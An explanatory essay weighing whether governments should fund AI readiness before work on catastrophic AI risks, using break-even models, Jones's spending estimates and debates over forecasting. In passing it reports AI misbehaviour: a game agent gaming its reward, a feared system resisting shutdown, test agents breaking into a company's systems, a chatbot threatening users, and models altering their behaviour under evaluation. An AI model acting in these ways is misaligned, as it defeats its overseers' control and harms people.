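# Whether AI readiness should come before future AI risks in governance

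## What it means to put AI readiness first

AI readiness is the degree to which a country, an institution or a population has the means to use, govern and withstand artificial intelligence. Some policymakers and scholars think governments should build it before addressing possible future catastrophes, such as those caused by machines that far surpass people in nearly every kind of thinking. Others answer that the catastrophes may happen before governments have built readiness, or that nobody can separate the two jobs. The disagreement might arise when a finance or digital ministry with one budget has to weigh a request for money to train teachers and regulators against a request for money to study and prevent dangers that have not yet occurred.

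Governments are asked to fund both AI readiness and work on future AI risks, for sums of roughly the same size. In October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said his government had put £100 million into a taskforce on AI safety, more than any other country (Computer Weekly, *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*, 2023). TechRadar's *The key to the UK's AI success* (2026) gives £187 million as the planned cost of a British programme to bring digital and AI learning into classrooms. The two figures are more than two years and a change of government apart, so no minister weighed one against the other. A minister who did would want to know exactly what "readiness first" required.

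### Readiness, capacity gaps and future risks

Readiness has three parts: skills, education and institutions. Skills are what people can do with AI now. The minimum is AI literacy, which means being able to use AI, judge its output and recognise its limits. FE News' *AI Readiness Can't Be Taught in a Classroom Alone* (2026) reserves "readiness" for the ability to apply that knowledge in a real job, where the tools keep changing and somebody is accountable for the result. Education produces these skills, but it changes slowly. According to techUK's *Tackling the AI readiness illusion* (2026), only one in four British school and college educators had received AI training that academic year, and 18% of secondary teachers felt confident teaching students about AI, while 45% of secondary students already used it in everyday learning. The piece draws on research by Pearson, an education company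 with a commercial interest in the gap looking large.

Institutions are the regulators, courts, ministries and employment services, together with the rules they work under. Their quality depends largely on state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions, including hiring, enforcing and buying competently. Weyl, Evans and White (2026), in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, give unemployment insurance in the United States as an example. It developed around mass layoffs at a single employer, and they doubt it can cope with a continuous, scattered shift of tasks from people to machines.

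A capacity gap is the shortfall between the skills, schooling, staff, money or powers that exist and those a task needs, so its size depends on the task. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) uses the idea broadly, arguing that talent, institutions and the governance of risk all lag behind the technology in less developed regions because aid projects mostly come in phases without lasting support. In South Africa the gap includes basic digital access. The government's draft AI policy, as Bruce (2026) quotes it in *In bits and bytes the next invaders are coming*, describes many citizens as cut off from digital services because they lack a connection, money or basic digital literacy.

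*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes a narrower gap, which makes it harder to count the new AI safety institutes as readiness. It says these institutes, of which only Kenya's and Singapore's are in the Global South, have no mandate to monitor systems already in use: "The institutions built to govern AI's future have no tools for AI's present." That would be too sweeping as a judgment of whole countries, since Singapore also has AI Verify, which The Straits Times' *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (2026) describes as a toolkit for checking whether a company's AI gives fair and robust results. Still, a ministry can fund a safety institute generously without narrowing this gap.

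In this dispute, a future risk is a harm that has not yet happened and that would come from AI systems more capable or far more widely used than today's. Such risks are hard to budget for because they "have not emerged yet, but could emerge quickly" (Karnofsky, *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, 2025). The standard example is superintelligence. The Brookings essay *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of it as a system "that greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

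The essay also explains why anyone would fear this. Developers have to give a system a goal, and they often specify it badly. Researchers once trained an agent to collect points in a racing game, and it learned to go round in circles collecting them without ever finishing the race. That does no harm in a game, but a system much cleverer than its makers and with a slightly wrong goal might resist their attempts to stop it, and might succeed. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026), a study of African governments' AI policies, also includes under this heading the concentration of AI-enabled power in a few states or companies and the weakening of democratic oversight.

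### Three versions of the claim

"Readiness first" can mean three things, and writers switch between them without saying so. Suppose a ministry has £100 million. In the order version, it spends the money on teachers and regulators until they reach an agreed standard, and only then starts work on future catastrophes. In the weight version, it funds both from the first day but unevenly, with perhaps £90 million for readiness and £10 million for future catastrophes. In the exclusion version, it drops the subject of future catastrophes altogether and would like newspapers and summits to do the same, because it thinks that discussing them does harm.

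The order version depends the most on timing, because it works only if the danger arrives late enough for the country to complete readiness and then build its defences. It also needs a point at which readiness counts as complete, which its proponents seldom specify. In *Beyond the AGI Spectacle*, Shehu describes "absorption capacity" as the rate at which people and organisations can take in new AI capabilities, adjust their practices and rules, and still keep meaningful oversight. If readiness is a rate, a ministry never finishes with it, and the order version ends up excluding future risks by default.

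The case for this version is strongest in poor countries. Iluobe and Selvan describe the argument, which they don't share, that AI safety is a kind of luxury good and that a government short of clinics, schools and infrastructure will naturally leave uncertain or distant risks for later. They reply first that disinformation, the misuse of surveillance and the displacement of workers have already reached African countries, and that dependence on foreign technology is building up now. Second, they argue that politics shapes the trade-off, since large technology firms influence which issues governments prioritize. The first reply is a strong objection to postponing all AI safety work, but a much weaker objection to regulating deepfakes today and postponing only work on the risks of superintelligence.

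The weight version can work even if future AI risks arrive soon, because work on both problems starts at once. It depends on the judgement that the next pound does more good spent on schools or regulators than on preventing a catastrophe, and that judgement can change from one budget to the next.

Nature's 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* calls in its title for dropping talk of future catastrophe. It argues that the prospect of an all-powerful machine spurs countries to race to build one, which helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. It also argues that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate while other communities are left out. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) adds that talk of extinction diverts the public and regulators from the concentration of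 economic and computing power. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* makes the more practical argument that unknowns multiply the further ahead one forecasts, so nobody can usefully plan around long-range forecasts.

Price and Connelly (2023) answered the editorial directly in *Nature and the Machines*. Both have directed Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so they were defending their own field. They called it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once. They also argued that excluding a risk requires much stronger grounds than doubt, because the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. In their Time article, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan likewise took extinction seriously and wanted present harms on the agenda too.

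Evidence against one version can leave the others unaffected. If someone showed that a competent body for testing advanced AI takes eight years to build, that would count against the order version, because the ministry should already have started. The 90-to-10 split could still be right, as long as the smaller share pays for the testing body. If trials showed that teacher training barely changes what pupils learn, £90 million would look like too much, but that would be no reason to think superintelligence is near. If surveys found that people who read about extinction care no less about biased algorithms, the diversion argument for exclusion would fail, but the complaint in Nature about an arms race and the case for spending most of the money on schools would be unaffected.

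### Two advocates and an opponent

The Brookings essay argues that urgent risks should come first and get most of the attention, but not all of it. Its summary refers to "more urgent issues and AI harms that should first be addressed", and the text asks policymakers and researchers to "devote the bulk of their time and energy" to urgent risks. The writer still thinks it crucial that policymakers understand the existential threat, and expects protective measures to become necessary. The writer also wants research on the misbehaviour of present models to continue, partly because it might offer clues about the more distant threat.

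This argument assumes that resources are scarce and time is ample. Later events have weakened the second assumption. In July 2025 the writer saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. A year later, Weyl and colleagues could cite internal data from the AI company Anthropic on models that had begun to help build their own successors. The writer also described policymakers as inclined to dismiss existential risk. By December 2026, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had told an interviewer he was "incredibly worried" about human extinction, according to LBC's *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction* (2026). This weakens the essay's claim that readiness should come first in order, though its claim that readiness deserves more weight can still rest on scarcity.

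Weyl and colleagues, two of whom work at Microsoft, also want to give readiness more weight, but with a different target. They call for far more investment in "reverse alignment". Ordinary alignment work tries to make AI systems pursue goals compatible with human values, whereas reverse alignment would rebuild institutions, norms, skills and rules so that societies can absorb those systems. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system will disappoint or do harm in a country whose courts, schools and labour offices are unprepared for it. They write that for every dollar spent on making AI more capable, "a tiny fraction" goes into this work.

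They give no figure for the fraction, and their comparison is with spending on capabilities. So the passage supports moving money to AI readiness from building AI, but not from research on catastrophe. They say that alignment researchers have been right to do what they do. Their precedents are industrialisation, electrification and the internet, each of which took decades of deliberate investment to absorb.

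People who would put future AI risks first think society does not have decades to adapt. In Daily Maverick, a South African news outlet, an AI researcher complained in November 2026 that public plans rest on an unspoken assumption that people will retrain, companies will adjust, and today's institutions will still make sense afterwards. The researcher thinks that within five to ten years, and perhaps sooner, AI could do a substantial share of valuable mental work, conduct advanced research without human intervention, and drive the development of better versions of itself.

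Two reports from that month make the worry more urgent. METR, which independently measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, probably mainly because of AI assistance. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a 35 to 65% chance that systems able to automate virtually all white-collar work would exist before 2028. The writer concedes that the METR evidence covers one company and that the forecasters are few and may well be wrong. But the objection to retraining does not depend on the exact date: "How will people earn incomes when an AI upskills faster than they do?"

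The article still supports readiness. The writer thinks people should learn to use current tools, and asks for independent experts who can evaluate advanced systems, institutions that can respond when those systems fail, and tests of economic policy against much more disruptive scenarios. All of this is capacity that takes years to build, and Weyl and colleagues would fund many of the same offices. The two sides disagree about how much time there is and whether retraining should be at the centre of the plan.

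Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, declined to rank AI readiness against future AI risks. The Straits Times reported in September 2026 that she wanted safeguards to grow alongside adoption, including a stronger national ability to evaluate advanced models. The salary of someone who can test frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, counts as spending on both readiness and future risk, so a ministry dividing one budget between the two would have to list it under both.

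### What "near-term" and "long-term" hide

Much of the argument goes on in the vocabulary of "near-term" and "long-term" issues, and Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, think the vocabulary is part of the trouble. They were writing about research agendas, but their point carries over to budgets. The two labels bundle together four separate scales:

- **Capability:** whether the problem comes from current AI or from much more advanced systems.
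- **Immediacy:** whether the effects on society come at once or far in the future.
- **Certainty:** how well anyone understands the problem, as against speculating about it.
- **Severity:** how large the harm could be.

These are the names Iluobe and Selvan use; the original terms are capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity. Considering the scales separately reveals cases that fit neither label. An unfair algorithm in use today, for example, is a current capability that could entrench inequality for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that researchers neglected such cases because they belonged to neither camp. A regulator's inability to audit software could also have lasting effects, because the contracts and standards a government adopts now are hard to undo later. One kind of risk classed as "future" has already occurred. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security test broke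 into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though the Daily Maverick writer warns against extrapolating from a test with reduced safeguards.

The labels also make people talk past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni cited a survey of experts to argue that superhuman AI posed no existential threat because it was not coming soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on it coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone say the real disagreement is about how important and how tractable work on the problem is today.

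Clearer terms will not end the dispute. Prunkl and Whittlestone grant that working on extreme harms and working on well-understood ones are "somewhat in tension", which is the difficulty the ministry faces. The tension is partly moral, since a person who gives priority to the worst-off people alive will probably favour work on fairness and social justice whatever the forecasts. Waiting for more certainty also carries a risk. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* describes this as the Collingridge dilemma, in which nobody can predict a technology's effects well early on, and by the time the effects are clear it is often too late to change them.

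### The questions of fact

Setting the moral differences aside, a good deal of the dispute turns on things that evidence could in principle settle, or at least narrow.

- How likely are the catastrophes, and how much could work done now lower the odds? Without rough answers, a ministry needs some rule for comparing a certain shortfall with an uncertain disaster.
- Can a society get through a catastrophic harm by resilience, the ability to absorb, limit and recover from it? Or does only prevention help, meaning limits on building, training or releasing dangerous systems? If resilience works, much spending on readiness is already spending on safety.
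- How big is the capacity gap, and do the published indices of readiness measure it?
- Do teaching, training and AI assistance close the gap, and by how much?
- Does a government need strong state capacity before it can do anything useful about advanced AI? The order version leans heavily on a yes.
- How soon could the dangers come? The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* locates AI's impact in diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use, and finds speed limits at every stage on the way there. If that is right, institutions have time to adapt. If AI is already speeding up AI research, they may not.
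- What do governments, experts and the public want done first, at the AI summits and in the United Nations' dialogue on AI as well as in opinion polls? The answer bears on what a minister can get through a cabinet more than on what she ought to do.
- Does concern for one kind of risk really take attention or money from the other? The diversion argument for exclusion stands or falls with this one.

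## Weighing a certain gap against an uncertain catastrophe

The main theoretical reason for putting AI readiness first is that gaps in readiness, such as untrained teachers, can be observed now, while the case for spending money to prevent an AI catastrophe rests on arguments and forecasts. Several economists and philosophers have tried to work out how strong a reason this is.

### What each side has in its favour

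The benefits of readiness are more certain. Schools, hospitals and courts already have to deal with AI, so better skills help them now. The methods are also familiar, since governments have trained teachers and hired inspectors for generations, though how much AI training achieves is a separate empirical question. Readiness also helps in most futures. If AI progress stalls, a country with competent regulators and a literate workforce is still better off, whereas a programme to prevent a catastrophe that was never going to happen may achieve nothing.

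In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should choose policies that are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible".

The case on the other side starts with the size of the loss. A government that neglects its schools for five years harms the pupils in them, but it can start repairing the schools in the sixth year, whereas extinction is permanent. Irreversibility matters even for smaller losses. Acemoglu and Lensman, in work that the economist Charles Jones summarises, showed that it can be best to delay adopting a transformative technology if its harm cannot be undone.

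Advocates of prevention add that hardly anyone pays for it. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) modelled what a rational person would give up to avoid extinction by AI, and their LessWrong summary put current spending at "close to zero dollars". That is true only relative to the stakes, since Britain's funding for an AI safety taskforce was of the same order of magnitude as its funding for digital learning in schools.

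People who compare charitable causes often judge them by scale (how much is at stake), tractability (how much of the problem extra money would solve) and neglectedness (how little others are already spending). Neglectedness matters because the first dollars usually go to the best opportunities. Preventing AI catastrophe rates well on scale and fairly well on neglectedness, so the argument tends to be about tractability.

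A reader commenting on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (a factor of more than 1,000) asked what its calculation assumed about risk reduction per dollar. The reader also noted that many people working to reduce the risk accuse one another of increasing it.

### A break-even test

Suppose a ministry has $100 million to spend. Every number in this example is invented. If the money goes to readiness, the country gains b, which we can set at $300 million in better work, fewer mistakes and competent regulation. If it goes to prevention, the expected gain depends on p, the chance of a catastrophe, r, the share of that chance that the money removes, and L, the loss if the catastrophe happens. Prevention is the better use of the $100 million when

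p × r × L > b

Let L be $10 trillion, about a third of what the United States produces in a year. That would be a terrible disaster, but one that most people survive. To break even, p × r has to exceed b divided by L, which is 0.00003, or three in 100,000. If p is 1%, the money must remove 0.3% of the risk, lowering it from 1% to 0.997%. No one could observe a change that small, so the minister would have to take it on trust.

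Readiness may also reduce catastrophic risk, because a regulator who can audit a hiring algorithm may also be able to help when a more dangerous system appears. If $100 million of readiness removes a fifth as much risk as the same money spent on prevention, prevention has to beat b plus a fifth of its own effect, and the break-even point rises to 0.0000375. At p = 1%, the money spent on prevention must then remove 0.375% of the risk, so an overlap of a fifth changes little. But an overlap of four fifths would multiply the original threshold by five. The size of the overlap depends on whether a society can absorb a catastrophe or has to stop it at the source.

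| Chance of catastrophe (p) | Share of risk the money must remove, no overlap | With an overlap of one fifth | With an overlap of four fifths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 3.75% | 15% |
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.375% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 0.03% | 0.0375% | 0.15% |

The answer also depends on whose losses the ministry counts. A small country that would bear 2% of the $10 trillion loss has an L of $200 billion. At p = 1%, its $100 million would have to remove 15% of the world's risk to beat spending on schools, which is unrealistic. The economist Judith Chevalier (2025) describes the resulting problem in *Existential AI risk*. If one country pays to make AI safer, every other country benefits, so each is tempted to let others pay. A poor country can therefore sensibly put readiness first, but if every country reasons the same way, nobody pays for prevention. This is a better argument for readiness in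 such countries than the claim that safety is a luxury, because it holds even if the catastrophe is likely.

Moral views affect b. Someone who thinks a dollar's worth of schooling for a poor child should count three times would raise b to $900 million and the break-even point to 0.00009. That person can accept all the forecasts of danger and still want more of the money spent on schools.

The weakest part of the calculation is r, which could be negative. Suppose a safety programme has a two-in-three chance of removing 0.6% of the risk and a one-in-three chance of adding 0.3%, perhaps because its research also helps companies build stronger systems. On average it removes 0.3%, which is break-even at p = 1%. If the chance of adding risk is one half, the average falls to 0.15% and readiness is the better choice.

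### Doing the two in turn or together

So far the ministry has been choosing between skills and safeguards. If "readiness first" is only a claim about order, the ministry builds both, but the safeguards come later. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that building skills takes five years and building safeguards, such as a body able to test and halt dangerous systems, takes three. A government that finishes the skills before starting on the safeguards has both in year 8. If it starts them together, it has the safeguards in year 3 and the skills in year 5.

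The order matters only if the danger arrives between years 3 and 8, because neither plan has safeguards ready before year 3 and both do after year 8.

How much it matters depends on how the risk is spread over time. If p stays at 1%, L at $10 trillion and r at 0.3%, safeguards that are always ready in time would be worth $300 million.

| When the danger might arrive | Value lost under either plan | Value lost only by going in turn | Value kept under either plan |
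|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread over 20 years | $45 million | $75 million | $180 million |
| Evenly spread over 10 years | $90 million | $150 million | $60 million |
| Only between years 3 and 8 | $0 | $300 million | $0 |

Working on both at once also has a drawback if the programmes compete for the same scarce staff. If this reduces the value of the skills programme by a tenth, or $30 million, starting both together is better whenever the chance of danger between years 3 and 8 exceeds 0.1%. With a 1% risk spread evenly over 20 years, that chance is 0.25%, so the government should start both together. With the same 1% spread over a century, it is 0.05%, and the order version is better. A person can therefore defend the order version while accepting that AI might be catastrophic, but only if they believe the danger is either very unlikely or a long way off.

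Real lead times are harder to predict than three and five years. Chevalier describes how the United States prepared for asteroids. In 2005 Congress required NASA to find and track, by 2020, at least 90% of the larger objects that pass near the Earth, but at first it provided very little money. Substantial funding and serious work on deflecting an asteroid came ten years later, in 2015. NASA changed the path of a harmless asteroid in 2022, seventeen years after the law.

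Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, also thinks the ability to put safeguards in place is lagging behind the pace of AI, and he called this gap "a critical challenge" in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

If AI keeps changing, the skills people learn in year 1 may also be useless by year 8. If the value of those skills falls by a fifth each year, only about a third is left after five years, so b shrinks from $300 million to roughly $100 million and the break-even point drops to 0.00001. This would favour building safeguards first and teaching skills last, when teachers know what pupils will need.

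But the worry doesn't apply equally to all readiness measures. Instructions for a particular chatbot go out of date quickly, while the habit of checking an answer, or a regulator's legal power to demand documents, should last much longer. Safeguards can go out of date too, because a safety test that worked on one generation of models may fail on the next. According to AAP, models can now alter their behaviour to suit their context, which makes safety tests harder to design.

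### Jones's estimate

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) is the best-known attempt to replace invented numbers with defensible ones. Jones starts from the Covid pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in lost economic activity to deal with a disease whose mortality was about 0.3%. American agencies value a typical life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than GDP per head. He reasons that a danger from AI at least as large as Covid may justify comparable spending.

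In his model, people choose how much to consume and how much to spend on reducing a one-time risk of extinction at the end of a fixed period. In the baseline, the risk is 1%, the period is ten years, and spending can eliminate at most half of the risk. Spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. People in the model care only about their own lives, not about future generations.

Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The best annual rate rises to 16.9% if the danger is five years away and falls to 10.2% if it is twenty years away, because a longer period of spending makes up for a lower annual rate. Giving weight to one future generation as large as the present one raises the best rate to 29.5%.

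Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn values, letting the risk vary between 0 and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in the 33.1% of runs where the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. With the other baseline values unchanged, a risk of 0.1% is low enough to make optimal spending zero.

In January 2026 Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount to spend was at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

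The baseline result looks odd given its inputs. GDP per head is about $85,000, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years comes to about $134,000 a person. That spending cuts the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The draft appears to set ten years of spending against one year of consumption. If the whole decade counts as a cost, the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best spending at a 1% risk is zero. The risk would have to be about two and a half times higher for the first dollar to be worth spending.

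This makes the result depend much more on the probability than Jones suggests in his summary, which is a reason to treat the 8% as an illustration. It doesn't refute his argument, since he cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the existential risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

Another economist, Danial Lashkari, doubted in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”* that one could separate spending on safety from decisions about how fast to develop AI, because most proposals for reducing the risk also affect development. For comparison, Lashkari noted that the United States spent about 0.6 to 1.2% of GDP on limiting climate change, and that total investment in AI was then about 1%.

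Chevalier asked what governments actually pay to avoid extinction. She roughly estimates that American asteroid defence cut the chance of a collision that would wipe out the US population by about 12 in a million over ten years, at a cost she generously puts at $3 billion. That is about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the figure Jones uses after allowing for people being ten years older. She also cites a poll in which only 9% of Americans thought NASA should not do this work at all, so hostility to the idea can't explain the low spending. People may find extinction less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, but Chevalier also suggests that the public has trouble judging very small probabilities, which would mean that governments spend too little.

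### Can anyone know the probability?

All of these calculations need a value for p, and Narayanan and Kapoor think no one can supply one fit for public policy. A forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, as car insurers do, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. A forecaster can also derive a probability from a reliable theory. This works for asteroids because physicists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the rare large ones, but there is no equivalent theory of technological progress and politics. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a long forecasting tournament in 2022, the higher estimates from AI experts and the lower ones from professional forecasters differed by a factor of at least 100.

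A good track record doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other was better. Someone who habitually puts one-in-a-million risks at 1% could therefore have an excellent record.

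Their objection is partly political. A state that restricts what people may build owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and a guess does not meet that standard.

A hundredfold disagreement about the risk makes a large difference to the break-even test. At p = 12%, the money has to remove 0.025% of the risk, which looks achievable. At p = 0.12%, it has to remove 2.5%, which looks much less so. In Jones's model, lowering the assumed risk from 1% to 0.1% reduces the recommended spending from a sixth of GDP to zero.

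One reply is that a ministry needs to know only whether the probability of catastrophe is above or below the threshold at which its decision would change. A doctoral researcher, whose emails the AI critic Gary Marcus quoted in his newsletter, argued that a probability of doom matters only as it relates to particular decisions, so the first step is to determine these thresholds. Most of the disputed range may lie on one side of the threshold for a cheap programme with broad benefits, but perhaps not for a ban on open models.

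Molly Hickman's *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) answered Narayanan and Kapoor more directly. Hickman works for Metaculus, a forecasting platform, so she has a stake in the matter. According to a summary of her post on the Effective Altruism Forum, two of her reasons for keeping probabilities are that they let people see who predicts AI progress accurately and that they complement other tools such as scenario planning. The first reason applies to forecasts of progress over the next few years, which Narayanan and Kapoor accept. It applies much less to forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be left to check them.

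The best short reply came from Aryeh Englander, a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI Snake Oil. He accepted that the forecasts were unreliable, but asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could then be confident that restricting AI was unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. He agreed that policies should be helpful if the risk is negligible, and asked whether they shouldn't also be helpful if it is high.

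Economists have a formal version of that question. When several probabilities are plausible and there is no way to choose between them, a cautious person may pick the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Lashkari suggested that this attitude, called ambiguity aversion, might suit AI risk better than Jones's method, which treats the probabilities as known. In the invented example, suppose p is between 0.1% and 10% and the prevention programme removes 0.3% of the risk. Prevention is then worth between $30 million and $3 billion, compared with $300 million for readiness. A ministry that judges policies as if the risk were negligible chooses readiness, while one that fears the worst case chooses prevention. Both know equally little about p, but they disagree about how a government should act under that uncertainty.

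### Very small chances of very large losses

If L is large enough, the catastrophe outweighs the certain gap however small p and r are. Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* quotes a famous example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who put the loss from an existential catastrophe at more than 10^16 lives, counting people who would otherwise be born later. Cutting the risk by one millionth of one percentage point would then be worth at least a hundred million lives. On this reasoning, a school would always be worth less than a project with a tiny chance of preventing the catastrophe.

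Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of infinite reward outweighs any sacrifice. Many people take such a conclusion as a sign that the method is flawed, since anyone can invent a huge loss and demand money to prevent it.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, disputes the size of L. The first mistake is to count a reduction in cumulative risk, the total danger over the whole future, when people today can usually affect only the risk in their own period. If they get humanity through this century, it still has to get through the next one. The second is to ignore this background risk. If the chance of extinction is 10% in every century, humanity can expect about nine more centuries after surviving this one, so saving it is worth about nine centuries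 of life, not millions. At 1% a century, it is worth about ninety-nine. The third mistake is to neglect population dynamics, for example by assuming that the future will hold as many people as it could support. In the version published in *Ethics* (2024), Thorstad argues that correcting all three mistakes may lower the value of preventing extinction enough to threaten the case for it.

His argument is strongest against people whose case depends on the far future. It has little force against the $10 trillion in the invented example, and it doesn't apply to Jones's baseline, which gives future people no weight. Jones notes that the philosophers Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley have also concluded that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, with no weight on future generations, can justify large spending to prevent catastrophe.

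A small probability is also different from a vanishing one. The break-even point of three in 100,000 is more than twice the risk reduction that Chevalier credits to American asteroid defence, and few people think Congress was taken in by Pascal's wager when it funded that defence. Societies buy protection against chances of this size quite often. Bostrom's example, by contrast, concerns one chance in a hundred million, with a payoff that comes almost entirely from people who do not yet exist. A ministry can refuse to act on numbers like Bostrom's and still fund protection against a 1% risk.

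The comparison with asteroids is limited because astronomers know the chance of a collision from data and know what would deflect the object, while for AI both p and r are guesses. Multiplying them can give a number that looks reasonable but has no sound basis. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also objected that we can ask what an asteroid would do if people did nothing, but AI has no comparable baseline. Companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them, so it's unclear which risk a government's money would reduce.

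### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), whose advisers included nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI changes quickly, while evidence about its risks is slow to appear and difficult to assess. Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm.

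This dilemma resembles the older Collingridge dilemma, but here the difficulty is a shortage of proof about specific risks. It also applies to readiness, because a government can entrench a useless curriculum as easily as a useless safety rule.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell think that people often demand evidence to avoid acting. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), they recall that the tobacco industry around 1965 and the fossil fuel industry around 1985 asked for more proof to delay regulation. They found a similar tone in a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing a California AI safety bill. They also criticised an article by seventeen researchers that called for a high standard of evidence before governments commit to costly policies. Five of the seventeen had industry affiliations that the article did not disclose. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but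 it doesn't show that the seventeen were wrong about evidence.

Their stronger point is that the available evidence can be incomplete or misleading. Companies decide what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, so crude prejudice in a model gets more attention than subtle bias. An absence of past disasters can mislead too. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes made it easier to discount warnings about the tenth. Governments that wait passively for evidence may never get it if nobody has a reason to produce it.

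Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, as a food law might ban an ingredient. Process regulation limits how they go about it, as a food law might require a nutrition label. They concede that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

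They list fifteen such measures, including a register of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the fifteen as of February 2025, while Britain and Canada had each fully adopted only one, a national AI institute. They say a badly drawn registration rule would at worst burden a few companies with unnecessary paperwork. Some object that such rules lead to heavier ones, but they argue this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, as evidence is meant to do.

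Incident reporting is a partial way out of the ranking problem. It passes Narayanan and Kapoor's test because it would be worth having even if superintelligence never came, and it would also improve everyone's guesses about p and r. It could take effect during the years when the order version leaves the country without safeguards. The idea has support well beyond the people who proposed it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points on which AI researchers around the world agree, calls on governments to establish "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for frontier developers.

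Casper and colleagues probably underrate the burden of reporting rules, however, because they count the burden on companies and pay little attention to the burden on the state. A government needs staff who can read the risk assessments, notice what a company has left out and know what to ask next. Without them, it will collect documents that nobody uses. A country that lacks such staff may have to fund regulators before reporting rules can do any good.

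## Resilience and prevention as rival approaches to catastrophic risk

Readiness looked better in the break-even test the more that spending on it also reduced the risk of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject using probabilities of doom to guide policy, have made the fullest argument that such spending does reduce the risk. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they predict that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. They want governments to make networks, hospitals and public institutions harder to damage, and with few exceptions they oppose limits on who may build AI.

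"AI as Normal Technology" treats harm as a normal part of new technology. In the journalist Derek Thompson's summary of its view, new technologies normally produce bubbles or monopolies, displace some workers, go through a dangerous period before regulators catch up, and start contests between attackers and defenders.

### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor divide a technology's progress into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, such as a code editor that writes part of the program. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion happens as use spreads and firms, laws and habits change to suit it. They expect obstacles at every stage to slow AI down, so a sudden advance in methods need not produce sudden economic growth.

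Innovation is slow where developers cannot practise safely. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve as better driving produces better data, but developers needed more than two decades because mistakes on real roads can kill people. Developers also cannot train models on the large share of companies' knowledge that is only in employees' heads.

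AI adoption is slow where errors can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis shows why institutions are cautious. It looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it partly repeated what doctors had already worked out.

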